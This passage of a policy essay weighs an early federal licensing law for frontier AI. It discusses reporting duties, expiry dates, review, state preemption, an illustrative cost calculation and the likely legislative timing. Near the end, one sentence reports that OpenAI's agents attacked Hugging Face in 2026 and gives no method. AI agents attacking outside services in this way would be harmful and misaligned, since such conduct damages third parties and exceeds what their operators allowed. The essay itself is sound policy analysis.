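Supporters and critics of an early license disagree mainly about how much an agency can learn without one. In voluntary testing, evaluators see the models that companies choose to share, but they are less likely to learn about a failed security test or a quarrel between a safety team and a product team. A compulsory reporting law would close much of that gap without requiring companies to get permission. A license would also give the agency practice in deciding, for example, whether a repair is good enough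 or whether a safety officer has real authority. That practice is useful, but it is a smaller benefit than the phrase "learning by doing" suggests.

Years can pass between enacting a law and learning from it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology makes this point in a markup of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Khan writes that four years later, the incidents they had to report still had no settled definition. A first AI law could avoid this delay by listing its first reportable events in the statute.

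### Can a small law be changed?

Winter and Bullock object to early rules mainly because governments have been bad at predicting how technology will develop. They add that regulatory systems are "much stickier and more path-dependent" than people expect, so rules based on a wrong prediction may be hard to correct. The American laws on chemicals and airline routes, which each lasted about 40 years, are good evidence for this.

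Recent AI laws are evidence against this argument. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based on giving notice, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission announced plans to revise the EU's AI Act before it was fully in force, and that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. Both changes lightened or postponed duties on companies. A first version might therefore be easy to change but get weaker with each change.

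Neither example is conclusive, because companies had not yet built their operations around those laws. A law may become harder to change once firms have paid to comply and want their competitors to pay too. Congress can prepare for this by including an expiry date, a mandatory review or thresholds that an agency can change.

An expiry date ends the law unless Congress renews it, but Congress may let a useful law lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed during the government shutdown of October 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House draft on AI would extend the 2015 act through fiscal year 2035. Congress may also renew a bad law with little change. It attached an expiry date to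 16 surveillance provisions after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Expiry works best for powers that a president might abuse. The June 2026 letter that took Anthropic's models offline showed how suddenly an administration can act, and a licensing law would give it another way to pressure companies. If an emergency power is permanent, a president who wants to keep it can veto its repeal, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. If the power expires, either house can end it by declining to renew it. But if reporting and security duties expired too, a president who opposes regulation could veto their renewal. A first version could therefore let the power to halt models expire after, say, four years, and keep the reporting and security duties in force until Congress repealed them.

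An expiry date doesn't prevent abuse before that date. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favoritism. Those limits would help only if courts enforced them promptly and the president couldn't use export law to get around them.

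A compulsory review keeps the law in force and makes the agency reconsider it. But the agency may just defend its own work or adopt whatever the largest companies suggest. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Public notice, comments and written reasons offer some protection, but they slow revision.

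If Congress delegates the details to an agency, the agency can change them without a new act. An opinion article in Colorado Politics, *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026), suggests that Congress set lasting principles and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, develop the tests. This is a sensible way to update a compute threshold or a list of evaluations. But Congress should itself decide whether a company needs permission to train a model, because courts expect it to and because a later administration could otherwise add or remove the requirement.

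### Would the standards arrive anyway?

Khan finds that the most important duties in OpenAI's plan depend on methods that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), and no established group of certified assessors. Opponents of early licensing can fairly ask what the license would test.

Waiting will help somewhat, because researchers are improving their tests without a licensing law and developers have commercial reasons to want reliable models. But a developer has less reason to pay for a test that might delay its product. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

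A legal deadline doesn't guarantee good standards, as the EU found when its standards bodies finished late. But a law can require developers to provide evidence and pay for testing, which they would not have to do while legislators waited. This supports starting with duties that inspectors can already check and adding pass marks for dangerous-capability tests later.

Critics also worry that a license would make people trust models too much. A May article in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting a model will meet, since some of the tools don't exist yet, and proposes continuous evaluation in real use. This is a strong objection to a law that relies mainly on testing before release. It is weaker against one that also requires incident reports and gives examiners access throughout the year, although customers may still take "licensed" to mean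 "safe".

### Federal law and the order of events

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, may be the hardest part of an early law to get right. Congress can cancel a state law in one sentence, but a federal agency needs years to hire staff and develop tests. Khan warns that if Congress starts with preemption, the state law will be gone before the federal system works. California would lose duties and penalties that are already in force.

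Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. Even with this time limit, if the federal agency took two years to get ready, the country would have neither system for two years and only the federal system for the third. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against preempting state laws, predicting that the industry would use the provision to challenge those laws in court.

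Supporters of a single national rule reasonably object to complying with many different ones. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, argues that a federal law must be preemptive because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging frontier safety laws, which only three states have passed and which cover a few large developers.

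Knapp replies that the states with frontier AI laws are copying one another and so creating something like a national standard. He also fears that the fight over preemption will block a law that most people want.

Congress could make preemption conditional. ARI would allow no preemption until a strong federal system exists, and then only on the specific matters that system covers. The new outline of the FRONTIER Act uses "floor preemption", which leaves more protective state laws in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour federal deadline for reporting incidents would be stricter than California's usual 15 days but weaker than its 24 hours for imminent danger, so a court would have to compare the laws duty by duty.

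The condition should depend on events that outsiders can verify, because an agency that could declare itself ready would be tempted to do so early. For example, California's reporting rule could stay in force until the federal agency had opened a staffed reporting office and the federal duty had applied to every covered company for six months. If the federal duty later lapsed, the state rule would apply again.

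### An expected-cost comparison

A simple calculation shows how the conclusion depends on the assumptions. All the numbers are invented. Suppose the choice is between a law now and the same law in three years. In each of those years there is a 2 percent chance of an AI accident that costs $500 billion, and the law would reduce that chance by a fifth. The expected saving is:

3 × 0.02 × $500 billion × 0.20 = $6 billion

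The law costs $1 billion a year, mostly in compliance and delay. There is also a 10 percent chance that bad rules become locked in and cost another $20 billion. The expected cost is:

3 × $1 billion + 0.10 × $20 billion = $5 billion

The early law is better by $1 billion. If it reduces the risk by 15 percent instead of 20, the saving falls to $4.5 billion and waiting is better. The break-even point is a reduction of about 17 percent.

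| Assumption changed | Expected saving | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| Law reduces the risk by 15 percent | $4.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Law costs money at once but has no effect in the first year | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Chance of lock-in is 20 percent | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| Yearly chance of the accident is 4 percent | $12 billion | $5 billion |

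Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. The least certain is how much a first version would reduce the risk, because no country has tried one. The third row shows the value of requirements that work from the first day. In the fourth, halving the chance of lock-in would save as much as a year of compliance costs, which is why revision matters so much to the case.

A supporter of early action could say that $500 billion is far too low an estimate of the loss from an accident that kills millions of people. With a loss of $5 trillion, the expected saving would be $60 billion. Winter and Bullock warn against basing the whole decision on an enormous possible loss, because the possible benefits of AI are enormous too. A powerful system might help prevent a pandemic, and a law that delayed it would then lead to more deaths. This is a better argument against a pause or a slow approval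 process than against security inspections, which would delay most models only slightly.

### Disclosure, a pause or more waiting

Congress could start with transparency alone. Khan says the government could set up this part of OpenAI's plan fastest, because companies already publish safety reports and California's law and the EU's code of practice provide templates. It would cost little and do little damage if it turned out badly. But under OpenAI's plan, developers would write the reports and decide what to leave out, and the yearly audit wouldn't check the omissions. Khan suggests filing a complete confidential version with a regulator, though even that wouldn't let the regulator stop unsafe tests.

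Another option is to pause frontier development until the rules exist. In December 2026 the group Irreplaceable began a campaign for this, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. AI companies, which can now continue development without the rules, would also have a strong reason to help finish them. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though they may not all support a halt. A pause would delay useful models along with dangerous ones and leave foreign developers free to continue. To enforce it, the government would also need to know who was training which models and be able to inspect those developers, so it would have to build much of a licensing agency anyway.

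Winter and Bullock offer the best plan for waiting. It would leave the government better prepared even if AI progress stalled, and its main cost would be public money. They reject a licensing system that allows only models "already proven to be safe", but the minimal license doesn't require that proof. They also accept that binding rules may become necessary if serious dangers to public safety appear. They wrote in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack is a reason to think such dangers are closer, although it killed nobody and we can't tell from one incident what rules would have worked.

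The rules on AI may also get weaker if Congress does nothing. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already displaces some of them. EPIC, a privacy group, says the commission lacks the power to do this. In Utah, the White House opposed a Republican's frontier AI bill, which then died in the state senate.

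### The earliest plausible dates

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for a law, but the president can still veto it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if all Democrats agreed, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

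The current Congress is unlikely to act first. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) quote Republican Senator John Kennedy, who said in September that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the session after them. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees some openings in the next Congress. Its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points to interest from both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

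Democrats have not settled on a bill either, and AP reports that they have no clear consensus on the main ideas or on preemption. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Representative Lori Trahan may advance her rewritten FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, which would make it easier to strengthen the bill but harder to override a veto.

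The new Congress meets in January 2027. If committees started at once and agreed on a text by summer, a bill might reach the president that fall. Supporters could also attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually passes in December and presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Most Republicans wanted that bill, however, and they might remove a licensing law from a future defense bill before voting for it.

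If a law passed in late 2027 and the agency took nine months to hire examiners and accept applications, the first provisional licenses would come in the second half of 2028. The first compulsory revision would follow in 2030. If Trump blocked every bill, supporters would have to wait for the next president, who takes office on January 20, 2029. If a law passed that summer, the first licenses would come in the spring of 2030. Until then, state laws would be the main binding American safety rules for frontier developers, unless Congress or the courts set them aside.
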